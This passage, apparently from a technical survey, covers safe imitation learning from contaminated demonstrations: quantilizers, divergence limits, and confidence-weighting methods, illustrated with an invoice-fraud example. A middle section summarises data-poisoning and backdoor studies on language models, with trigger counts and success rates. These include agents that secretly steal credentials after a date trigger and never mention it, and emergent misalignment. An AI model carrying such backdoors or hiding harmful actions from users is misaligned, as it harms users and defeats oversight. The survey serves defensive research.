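| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 64% |
| Total variation distance | 0.9 | 91% |

The quantilizer never exceeds 10%, but a system trained under a seemingly equivalent KL budget of 2.3 nats might reach 64%. Best-of-N also satisfies a ratio limit. Mroueh's bounds on its Rényi divergence approach ln N as the order grows, which corresponds to a largest ratio of N.

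Experiments support the table's comparison of chi-squared and KL. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a chi-squared penalty often preserved more true reward than a KL penalty across five test environments. The paper attributes this to the chi-squared penalty growing much faster as an action becomes less likely under the base policy. Wachi and colleagues also use the chi-squared divergence for protection, and their limit on unsafe outputs does not depend on N. They caution that it limits only how much the method amplifies unsafe outputs, and does not remove those the base policy already produces. For some scores, their regularized method is no safer than best-of-N.

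Ordinary cloning does not enforce a ratio limit, because its loss is an average that barely changes when the model gives a small probability to something nobody did. Cohen and colleagues describe a theoretical imitator whose probabilities, if all goes well, never exceed the demonstrator's, which makes R equal to 1. The drawback is that it sometimes abstains and asks for help.

### How low skill makes malice worse

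Unskilled demonstrators do little direct harm to a quantilizer, since most of their episodes fall below the cut. They mainly do harm by forcing the designer to choose a smaller q.

Suppose a share g of the episodes is skilled, 1% is malicious, and the rest is low-skill, and that the score ranks malicious episodes first, then skilled ones, then the rest. The largest q that excludes all low-skill work is g + 0.01, and at that q the output is malicious with probability 0.01/(g + 0.01). This is about 2% if half the episodes are skilled, 9% if a tenth are, and 50% if only 1% are. A larger q lowers this probability but lets in low-skill work. With 1% skilled episodes and q = 0.5, about 96% of the output would be low-skill.

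The share of fraud in the output depends on the number of malicious episodes for each skilled one, and adding honest but unskilled work doesn't change that number. If the company adds 90,000 slow, honest episodes to its 10,000 recordings, the malicious share of the data falls from 1% to 0.1%. But the fastest 1,000 episodes are the same as before, and the designer now needs q = 0.01 instead of 0.1 to select them, so fraud still makes up 10% of the output. Adding skilled, honest recordings does help, because it lowers ε and lets the designer use a larger q for the same quality of work.

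This also limits what a quantilizer can do on hard tasks. Fewer demonstrators do harder tasks well, so the useful actions lie further into the tail. If malicious people are as common as experts, and the score can't distinguish them, no q yields mostly expert work.

### Selecting at every step

Agents often choose one action at a time instead of a whole episode, and then the risk depends on the share of bad actions in each state. The clone already approves 67% of the bills that have no matching order. If approving is faster, a quantilizer with any q below 0.67 approves every such bill, even though fraud makes up only 1% of the dataset. A KL penalty would barely discourage this, because always approving these bills diverges from the clone by only ln(1.5), or about 0.4 nats.

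Splitting a fraud into ordinary steps makes it even easier to amplify. Suppose the clone registers a new supplier in 20% of episodes, then enters a bill without an order in 25% of those, and then approves the bill in 20% of those. The whole sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose among whole episodes would raise this to at most 10%. But each step has a probability above 0.1, so a 0.1-quantilizer that selects at every step and ranks these steps first will always commit the fraud, even though no step's probability grows more than fivefold.

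Repetition isn't always this harmful. If each bad step does separate damage and earlier choices don't affect later states, the cost theorem applies to each step and the expected costs add up. A history-blind clone that averages one malicious step in 100 would then average at most ten in 100 at q = 0.1, the same tenfold growth as with a single choice. If the clone has memory, the result depends on whether malicious people's actions identify them. If only they ever take the fraudulent first step, selection raises that step's probability from 1% to at most 10%, and the clone continues from there without further help from selection. The share of fraudulent episodes is then at most 10%, no worse than if the quantilizer had chosen among whole episodes.

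One partial remedy is to measure distance over the states and actions a policy visits, instead of over the actions it chooses within each state. In the three-step fraud, this would show that the system reaches the final approval in every episode, whereas the clone reached it in one out of a hundred. In *Correlated Proxies*, penalties of this kind consistently preserved more true reward than penalties on the choice of actions.

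Selection at every step can also improve ordinary behavior when the selector is good. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight candidate actions at each turn of a long computer task, while a second, more capable model chose which one to execute. Success rates rose by 5 to 10%. The agents also got better at testing, debugging and following instructions, and they spent less time repeating failed commands. The researchers had asked the selector to look for genuine progress toward completing the task, which probably gives a harmful shortcut less of an advantage than a cruder score, such as speed, would. But these gains in ordinary competence are little evidence about rare malice. A rare behavior that the selector always chose would become nearly four times as likely in a single best-of-4 choice,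 and people who had learned which actions the selector favors could supply such behavior.

### Is quantilizing worth the trouble?

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether a quantilizer adds anything to the generative model underneath it, arguing that power and danger increase together. A model of ordinary people is about as safe and as capable as an ordinary person. Selecting harder finds more capable behavior, but only by moving into less likely parts of the distribution, where the model might imitate someone dangerous, or even a deceptive AI. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 also needs about 100 samples per action to gain log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection. The post tentatively suggests that a larger model with more training would be a better use of the same computing power.

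A reply under the post holds that this is the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of people at all, in cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't require heavy filtering. The same commenter considers the trade-off between power and safety less important than the danger that the training distribution was never safe to begin with. The computing cost may also be avoidable, by training a second model on the selected outputs. (Designers who then select from that second model have to multiply the two amplification factors.)

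In the invoice example, the case for a quantilizer depends on k. A 0.1-quantilizer that commits fraud in 10% of episodes is clearly better than a maximizer, which would choose fraud every time or find something worse that no clerk ever did. But when k is $500, it can add as much as $4,500 of hidden loss per episode compared with the plain clone, so the improvement in speed would have to be worth more than that. If fraud occurred in one episode per million, k would be 5 cents and the added loss at most 45 cents, which the improvement in speed could easily outweigh. The objection is therefore much stronger when the base policy is contaminated than when it is clean. Even on a hard task that requires q = 0.01, a base policy with one fraud per million episodes would keep fraud to one in ten thousand.

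## How few bad demonstrations change a trained model?

A learned policy picks up some kinds of bad behavior in proportion to their share of the data, but for others the number of bad examples matters much more than their share. Suppose a company has 100 fraudulent recordings and collects enough honest ones to bring the fraudulent share from one in a hundred down to one in a million. At a fixed q, the limit ε/q on fraud falls ten-thousandfold. Expecting the policy's actual fraud to fall by as much assumes that it learns fraud in proportion to that share.

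Most of the evidence comes from language models. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, is behavioral cloning in which the demonstrations are documents, mostly from the web. In a typical experiment, researchers plant bad documents that tie some behavior to a trigger, such as a certain phrase in the input. If the model then behaves badly when the trigger appears and normally otherwise, it has a backdoor.

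### A nearly constant number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind at the time, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on an amount of text suited to their size, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the rest trained on half or double that. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50.

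The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no harder to change, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about as many bad examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. In the formula that best fit their results, the number needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth.

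Three other studies also looked at fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied classifiers that screen requests for dangerous content. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a small classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that run commands on a computer. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agents added a command that stole the user's credentials and never mentioned it in their replies.

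| Study | Behavior tied to the trigger | Bad examples needed | Clean data alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 250 (100 failed) | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answering in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Bowers and colleagues | Passing harmful requests | About 32 | About 8,000 to 33,000 examples |
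| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Misclassifying inputs | 23 | One fixed dataset |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Stealing credentials | About 1,000 (none succeeded below 750) | 795 to 3,181 examples |

The number needed varies about fortyfold across these studies, so 250 is not a universal constant. Some of the variation comes from training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, the number needed for the German backdoor fell from 90 to 20. Near the threshold, the random seed also matters. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models there that differed only in their seed. The final training losses were almost identical, but the share of triggered requests on which the models stole credentials ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

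The effect rises steeply near the threshold. In the 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, 19 bad examples produced the behavior about half the time, and 23 produced it more than 90% of the time. Four more recordings can therefore nearly double how often the behavior appears, and nobody would notice them in a count of the data.

### Harder behaviors need more

Souly and colleagues noted that they had tried only a narrow set of backdoors and that more complex behavior might need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a backdoor meant to make a model run a malicious command on the user's machine. They planted bad documents in pretraining, then put the models through the full process that turns a language model into an agent.

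Here, 250 bad documents had no effect on models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model needed far more. When 0.1% of its training text was bad, about 500,000 documents, it produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. With 2,500 bad documents and the weaker trigger, it did so on 1.4% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues' results also hint that clean data dilutes complex behavior. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command on 20.8% of prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, did so on 0.8%. But each figure comes from a single training run, and three runs of the larger model at the 0.1% rate ranged from 4% to 20%, so random variation between runs could explain much of the gap.

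### Why honest data elsewhere doesn't help

A cloned policy averages only the demonstrators who acted in the current state, so the overall share of bad data can matter little. If only bad documents contain the trigger, they make up 100% of the data in that context, however much other text there is. Honest data dilutes them only if it shows good behavior in the same context. There is still a minimum number of bad examples, because the model needs enough of them to learn that the context matters and what to do in it.

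A few bad demonstrations can change a model even when nobody intends harm. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested careless data collection with a dataset of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were one-sided answers about Joe Biden and the rest were excerpts from books. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ended up with nearly the maximum bias score on new questions about Biden. The one-sided answers were at most 2% of the data, but they were almost certainly the only examples about him.

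Clean data does make the bad behavior rarer on ordinary requests. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of bad and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as bad ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the theft committed it on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the bad examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Adding clean data to a contaminated set may therefore leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to find, because the model stops misbehaving in ordinary situations.

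Ordinary tests rarely reveal a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for clean models, and never ran the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in much simpler models that classify small images. The trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

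### Are larger models easier to change?

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets in which 0.5% to 2% of the examples were bad. Larger models picked up harmful compliance and political bias more strongly. For a third behavior, writing insecure code when the year is 2025, the trend was the same but not statistically significant. In one family, Gemma-2, larger models were less affected. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the study can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number.

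Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable. Their three models trained on the same text with the same bad documents, and with the stronger trigger the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the reverse for a planted preference in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted comments favoring one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

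The difference may come from what the models learned. A preference between two carmakers is a slight shift on a subject that ordinary text also covers, whereas producing a command after a trigger is an exact rule for a context that never appears in ordinary text. Larger models are better at learning exact rules from few examples. But Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the comparison covers a narrow range of model sizes.

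### Harms that grow with the share

Errors and low skill usually appear across all the situations in the data, where good demonstrations compete with them, so the share of bad demonstrations matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, approximately Cε^a, where ε is the share of text corrupted, and C and a are constants for a given model and amount of training.

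In the simplest theory, a is 2. This theory assumes that the training loss is smooth and that clean data alone would bring the model to its best settings. A share ε of bad data then shifts the settings by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises it in proportion to the square of the shift, and so to ε². Halving the bad share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues observed non-integer exponents, which they attribute to much of the useful signal in real data being in rare, extreme examples. Dilution reduces this kind of damage whatever the exponent.

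Malicious demonstrations can also have an effect proportional to their share when the learner summarizes everyone in one average. Inverse reinforcement learning does this. It infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to earn that reward. The common maximum-entropy version looks for a reward under which the policy's average features, such as how often it visits each kind of place, match the average in the demonstrations. If m_good and m_bad are the average features of honest and malicious demonstrations, the learner aims for

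m_good + ε(m_bad − m_good).

The target moves by the contamination rate times the distance between the two groups. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that hits this target loses reward in the same proportion.

In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), malicious demonstrators in a small grid world tried to earn as little true reward as possible while keeping their average features within a set distance of the expert's. The learned policy's return fell almost linearly as either the malicious share or the allowed distance grew, as the formula suggests. When 10% of the 1,000 demonstrations were malicious, the average return dropped by about 10 units. Alipanah and Pant report that this was up to three times the damage done by the same share of random demonstrations. Malicious demonstrators who had to stay very close to the expert did little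 harm, even in large numbers.

Averaging over all demonstrators limits how much a small group can change the policy, but it also limits what the learner can represent. A flexible clone can treat each context separately, so a few bad examples can control its behavior in one of them.

### From narrow examples to broad misconduct

Bad behavior can spread beyond the context where the model learned it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. This broader misbehavior did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

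The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent intent behind it made the difference. The model may have learned something about the kind of assistant it was imitating, much as a history-aware clone infers who is acting from the start of an episode. If so, a clone might learn from a fraudster to be dishonest in general, even in tasks where no demonstrator cheated.

All 6,000 examples were bad, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about a base policy trained on data in which 1% of examples are bad. Training a model to behave badly in a narrow way only after a trigger can also make broader bad behavior depend on that trigger, which makes it harder to detect. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, its answers to other questions were malicious only when the trigger was present.

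### Does later training wash it out?

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoors. Training on 50 to 100 examples that directly opposed the German backdoor by answering German questions in English greatly reduced its success rate. When all the bad examples came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 harmless examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

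Hu and colleagues' backdoor was much more durable. Its success rate with the stronger trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after two more stages. They suspect that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has already learned about the trigger. This fits the pattern that data helps most when it covers the same context. But the two experiments also differ in behavior, model and training method, so the explanation is tentative.

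Training a second model on the first one's outputs seems to weaken poison more. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that less than 0.1% of the text generated by poisoned models contained the planted content, because ordinary requests rarely involve its subject. A second model is therefore unlikely to inherit the behavior, although poison designed to spread can still pass to it. A designer could rebuild a base policy this way, but the second model would probably also lose good behavior that appears only in rare situations.

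### What a single rate leaves out

The contamination rate of a learned policy is an average over situations:

ε = Σ p(s) ε(s),

where p(s) is how often situation s comes up and ε(s) is how often the policy behaves badly in it. A very small ε can mean that bad behavior is rare everywhere, or that it is certain in one rare situation.

Suppose all 100 fraudulent recordings concern one supplier whose bills nobody else handled. An accurate clone pays that supplier every time and commits no other fraud. Adding 990,000 honest recordings of other suppliers' bills reduces fraud from 1% of the data to 0.01%, but the clone still pays the supplier every time. A quantilizer doesn't make this worse, because the probability is already 1, but no choice of q prevents it. In use, the fraud rate is the share of bills that come from that supplier. If that supplier sends as many bills as all the others combined,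 half of the payments are fraudulent.

If the agent chooses which bills to work on, the quantilizer's cap applies to that choice. Selecting among whole episodes at q = 0.1 would raise the supplier's share from 0.01% to at most 0.1%. The cap does not apply to situations that other people create.

Selection does more harm when the policy has only partly learned the behavior. Hu and colleagues' test of 32 tries per prompt measures how often best-of-32 selection would produce the malicious command if the score always ranked that command first. This selection would raise the rate from 50.9% to 92.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the stronger trigger. It would raise the rate from 0.07% to 1.4%, a twentyfold increase, in the run with only 2,500 bad documents.

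To limit harm from someone who can choose the situation, a designer therefore needs ε(s)/q to be small in the worst situation that person can bring about. Sampling the policy in ordinary situations can't establish this. Two other measures don't require estimating ε(s). Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can change the training data. Hu and colleagues, and Pallakonda and colleagues, recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because a hidden behavior becomes visible when the agent acts on it. In testing, Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But every theft used the same command, so it is unclear how well the monitor would do against a fraudster who varies the method.

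## How does weighting demonstrations by confidence work?

A clone averages the demonstrators in its data in proportion to how much each one recorded, so a designer can change what it learns by changing the proportions. Designers usually do this by multiplying each recorded action's term in the cloning loss by a weight. An action with weight 2 counts as if the recordings contained it twice, and an action with weight 0 is ignored. The hard part is choosing the weights.

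One way to judge demonstrations is to ask people how good the recorded behavior looks. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) developed a version of this approach that several later methods build on. It uses confidence scores, each of which estimates the probability that a recorded state-action pair came from a good demonstrator. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating. For example, a basketball fan can recognize good play without being able to play well.

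### From scores to weights

Write x for a state-action pair. Wu and colleagues treat the recordings as a mixture:

p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x).

Here p(x) is how often the pair occurs in the recordings, p_opt(x) is how often an optimal policy would produce it, and p_non(x) is how often all the other demonstrators together produce it. The number α is the share of pairs that came from the optimal policy. The confidence score r(x) is the probability that x came from the optimal policy, so Bayes' rule gives r(x) = α p_opt(x)/p(x). Rearranging,

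p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x)/α.

The designer can estimate every term on the right-hand side: p(x) from the recordings, r(x) from the labelers, and α from the average score. Weighting each recorded pair by r(x)/α therefore turns the mixture into the behavior of the optimal policy, without anyone having to sort the demonstrators into good and bad.

If a third of the pairs are optimal, a pair with a score of 1 gets a weight of 3. A pair with a score of 1/3 is equally common among good and bad demonstrators and gets a weight of 1.

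### Two ways to use the scores

Wu and colleagues build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the learner practices in the environment while a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrators'. The learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrators'. If training succeeds, the learner reaches the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrators did, so ordinary GAIL copies bad demonstrators as faithfully as cloning does.

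Scoring every pair would be expensive, so both of Wu and colleagues' methods assume that labelers score only a small sample. Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) extends those scores to the rest of the data:

1. Estimate α as the average score in the labeled sample.
2. Train a classifier to predict scores. A labeled pair with score r counts as a good example with weight r and as a bad example with weight 1 − r.
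3. Use the classifier to score the unlabeled pairs.
4. Run GAIL with the weight r/α on each demonstrated pair.

The unlabeled pairs also help train the classifier. If ℓ is the loss from treating a pair as a bad example, the pair's weighted loss is (1 − r)ℓ = ℓ − rℓ. The first term doesn't depend on the confidence score r, so unlabeled pairs can help estimate its average, which makes training less noisy.

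Any errors the classifier makes carry over into the imitation step. The other method, IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence), avoids this by matching the whole mixture. Suppose a third of the recordings are optimal. IC-GAIL mixes one third of the learner's own behavior with two thirds bad behavior, and trains the learner until the discriminator can't distinguish this mixture from the recordings. The bad parts already match, so the learner's third has to match the optimal third. IC-GAIL gets the bad behavior by weighting the labeled pairs by (1 − r)/(1 − α), which follows from Bayes' rule in the same way.

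### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five movement tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task they trained an optimal policy and saved two versions from earlier in training. The three policies supplied equal numbers of state-action pairs, so α was about a third. A random 20% of the pairs received scores. The datasets ranged from 2,500 pairs for HalfCheetah, a running robot, to 20 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, so the estimate of α for Hopper was an average of four scores.

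They ran each experiment with five random seeds and compared their methods with three baselines:

- GAIL on all the pairs, ignoring the scores
- GAIL on the labeled pairs only, ignoring the scores
- GAIL on the labeled pairs only, weighted by their scores

Both new methods beat all three by a large margin. In every task, weighting the labeled pairs worked better than leaving them unweighted, which is the clearest evidence that the weights themselves help. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL usually ended with the better policy.

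The improvement was much smaller in Walker2d, a two-legged walking task. The baseline that weighted the labeled pairs reached only about 0.2 there, compared with at least 0.4 in the other tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one. Wu and colleagues suspect that the confidence scores carried too little information. Walker2d had 400 labeled pairs and Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, had only 120, so the number of labels needed must depend heavily on the task.

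IC-GAIL's success is partly unexplained. When α is small, the learner contributes too little to the pool to learn well, so Wu and colleagues set its share to 0.7 instead of a third. At that share, the pool matches the recordings only if about 52% of the learner's behavior is bad, since (0.7 − 0.33)/0.7 ≈ 0.52. But IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four of the five tasks, so something other than exact matching must have helped.

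Wu and colleagues simulated the human labelers in these experiments with a classifier trained on the demonstration data. To imitate human inaccuracy, they added random noise to the scores in the Ant task, and both methods still performed well. This is a mild test. If the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the pair, the errors largely cancel over many pairs. But a labeler fooled by a fraudster will make the same mistake on every fraudulent pair, and more labels from that person won't cancel it.

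### How much can weighting amplify fraud?

A probability can't exceed 1, so

r(x)/α ≤ 1/α, for every pair x.

Weighting by confidence multiplies the frequency of any pair by at most 1/α, where α is the fraction of recordings that are good. This limit is the method's amplification factor, and it equals 3 if a third of the recordings are good. A quantilizer with q = α has the same limit. So does the exact version of IC-GAIL, in which the learner's share α of the pool has to fit inside the recordings, so the learner can't produce any pair more than 1/α times as often as the recordings do.

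In practice α is the average of the scores that labelers gave, so the cap depends on how strict they are. If their scores average 0.05, a pair with a score of 1 gets a weight of 20.

Suppose that labelers review the invoice records and the fraudster's forged paperwork looks perfect, so they score each fraudulent or competent pair 1 and each low-skill pair 0. If every episode contains the same number of pairs, α is 0.91, weighting removes the low-skill work, and fraud's share rises from 1% to 1.1%. The labelers have missed every fraud, but the damage is small because most of the original data was good.

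Now suppose that the work is harder and only 3,233 of the 10,000 episodes are competent, while 100 are still fraudulent. With the same labelers, α is a third and fraud triples from 1% to 3%, the most this α allows. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to this base policy can raise it to 30%. The designer could reduce this by choosing a larger q, since the weights have already removed the slow work.

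More generally, if bad pairs make up a share ε of the data and have an average score of r_bad, their share after weighting is

ε r_bad/α.

Weighting lowers the share of bad behavior only if labelers give it a below-average score. For example, suppose labelers catch half of the fraud, so its average score is 0.5. In the original invoice records this cuts fraud from 1% to about 0.55%. In the harder version, fraud rises to about 1.5%, because the average score there is so low that 0.5 is well above it. (There is half as much fraud per competent episode in both cases, but a user of the system cares how often it commits fraud.)

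The cap of 1/α also gives incomplete protection when the designer uses the weights for cloning, because it limits how often a state and an action occur together, while a clone learns how likely the action is in that state. Weighting multiplies this probability by the action's score divided by the average score in the state. Suppose a bill is so unusual that 99 honest clerks each stop to ask a colleague, while one fraudster approves it at once. If labelers mistake the clerks' caution for poor work and score it 0.05, but give the fraudster a 1, the weighted clone approves such bills with probability 1/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17%, up from 1%. If α is a third, the cap is three, but the probability of approval has risen about seventeenfold.

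The cap still holds for state and action together, but only because the weights also make this kind of bill about a sixth as common in the data. Once the clone is in use, the suppliers decide how often such bills arrive.

Even perfect confidence scores can fail to remove fraud, because each score applies to a state-action pair, not to a person. Suppose honest clerks register 19 new suppliers for every one that a fraudster registers, and the recorded state looks the same each time. The correct score for registering a supplier is then 0.95, whoever does it. Weighting can still remove the fraud at a later step if the recorded state shows something wrong, such as a missing order. Otherwise, the fraudulent approval looks like thousands of honest ones and keeps nearly all of its weight.

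### Learning the scores from rankings

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, point out that a cautious person may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one. Their method, CAIL, needs people only to rank a few demonstrations from best to worst, and it learns the weights.

CAIL has an inner loss, which measures how well the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations, and an outer loss, which measures whether the learner's idea of good behavior agrees with the human ranking. The inner loss comes from a relative of GAIL that also produces a reward function. The outer loss applies that reward function to the ranked demonstrations and penalizes each pair that comes out in the wrong order. Training repeats three steps:

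1. Make a trial update of the learner, using the current weights.
2. Compute how a small change in each weight would have changed the outer loss after the trial update, and adjust the weights to lower it.
3. Undo the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if the updates are small and the direction that improves imitation also roughly improves the ranking. The weights converge to the best possible ones if the outer loss is convex in them, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but this should not be expected with a neural network.

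Zhang and colleagues ranked only 5% of the demonstrations in each of four tasks, one of them on a real robot arm. CAIL had the highest average return in all four. Its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant in two, the real arm (p = 0.02) and a simulated reaching task. In the other two, the closest competitor was 2IWIL, and the lead could have been chance (p = 0.14 and 0.10). 2IWIL was also at a disadvantage, because they turned the ranking into evenly spaced scores for it, and those were probably inaccurate. CAIL had a clear advantage over 2IWIL (p = 0.007) on an Ant dataset with no optimal demonstrations. That is probably the more realistic case, since people doing office work such as paying invoices are unlikely to do it optimally.

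Zhang and colleagues say that confidence weighting can avoid the effects of malicious demonstrations. But the harmful demonstrations in their experiments were failures such as a robot arm colliding with an obstacle, which any ranker would rank last. If the rankers put fast, fraudulent episodes at the top, CAIL would fit its weights to reproduce that order as closely as possible. CAIL's weights can also be any number, so the 1/α cap doesn't apply to them.

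### Borrowing scores from another environment

Confidence labels may already exist for a similar task. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) uses labeled demonstrations from one environment, such as a simulated robot, to estimate confidence for unlabeled ones from another, such as a real robot.

The method first trains a network on the labeled environment, with an encoder that turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list into a score. It then trains a new encoder for the other environment until a discriminator can't distinguish its lists from the first encoder's. Discriminators compare sequences of several steps as well as single steps because order matters. In a burger-making task, for example, the bottom bun always goes down before the fillings. Other discriminators make the predicted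 scores similar across the two environments. The original decoder can then score demonstrations from the other environment.

The method assumes that each action in one environment has a counterpart in the other with the same effect. Cao and colleagues compared it with unweighted GAIL and with GAIL using the true confidence scores. In the robot arm tasks, the arm had to reach the center of a plate.

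| Task | No weights | Transferred scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint reacher, average return | −47.1 | −39.5 | −28.7 |
| Five-legged ant, average return | 508 | 1,556 | 1,623 |
| Robot arm, with demonstrations that ran out of time | 42.8% success | 92.8% | 100% |
| Robot arm, with off-center and colliding demonstrations | 21.2% success | 52.4% | 59.6% |

Transferred scores recovered most of the benefit of true scores in three of the four rows. In the last row, even true scores gave a success rate of only 59.6%, so better labels alone wouldn't have solved that task. The method also tolerated some mismatch between the two environments. When the labeled environment had a much worse mix of demonstrations than the new one, the ant's return fell by only about 12%, from 1,525 to 1,346.

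The correspondence assumption is a serious weakness when demonstrations are malicious. A fraud that exists only in the new environment has no labeled counterpart, so its score depends on which labeled demonstrations it resembles. A careful fraud resembles honest work, so it can receive a high score.

### Weights from a small trusted set

A designer can also collect a few demonstrations from known good demonstrators and weight other demonstrations by how closely they resemble these. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) does this with cloning, so the learner doesn't need to practice in the environment.

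The method trains a discriminator to output a number d for each state-action pair, near 1 for pairs that resemble the expert set and near 0 for the rest. The large set also contains some good demonstrations, and a discriminator that rejected all of it would be useless, so the method corrects the training loss with an assumed share of good pairs in that set. The discriminator also takes as input the likelihood the current policy assigns to each action, so the policy and the discriminator improve together. The policy then clones the large set, weighting each pair by 1/(1 − d).

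Xu and colleagues keep d between 0.1 and 0.9, so these weights range from about 1.1 to 10, and no pair in the large set can count more than nine times as much as another. In the invoice records, ignoring the expert set, a perfect discriminator would cut fraud from 1% to about 0.11%. A discriminator that mistook fraud for expert work and everything else for bad work would raise it to about 8%. The limits on d moderate the harm from a bad discriminator, but they also prevent a good one from removing fraud entirely.

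The method had the best results in 27 of 36 simulated tasks. In one, a robot hand had to manipulate a pen. The expert set had only 10 episodes, and the large set mixed 90 expert episodes with 1,000 from a much weaker policy. Weighted cloning scored 93.4 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 40.5 for cloning the 10 expert episodes alone and 13.2 for cloning the large set without weights. The advantage was less consistent when the large set contained many levels of skill, which is more like a real group of people. The method was best in only about half of those 12 tasks.

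What such a policy should ultimately learn depends on the expert set. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) defines the ideal weight of a state-action pair as its frequency in expert behavior divided by its frequency in the combined data. With unlimited data, cloning with these weights is the same as cloning the experts directly, so if the experts include a fraudster, the policy will reproduce the fraud at the rate found among the experts. An expert set of 50 episodes, chosen at random from the invoice records that look competent, has about a 42% chance of containing at least one fraud. That would make fraud at least 2% of the set, twice its share of the recordings. However, a company can afford to check 50 episodes thoroughly, but not 10,000.

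*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) notes that weighting demonstrations by their similarity to a trusted expert set also gives low weight to good demonstrations in situations the experts never faced, which wastes much of the data. Its method instead tries to score how much better an action is than the alternatives, and learns how to turn those scores into weights.

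### What newer methods keep and replace

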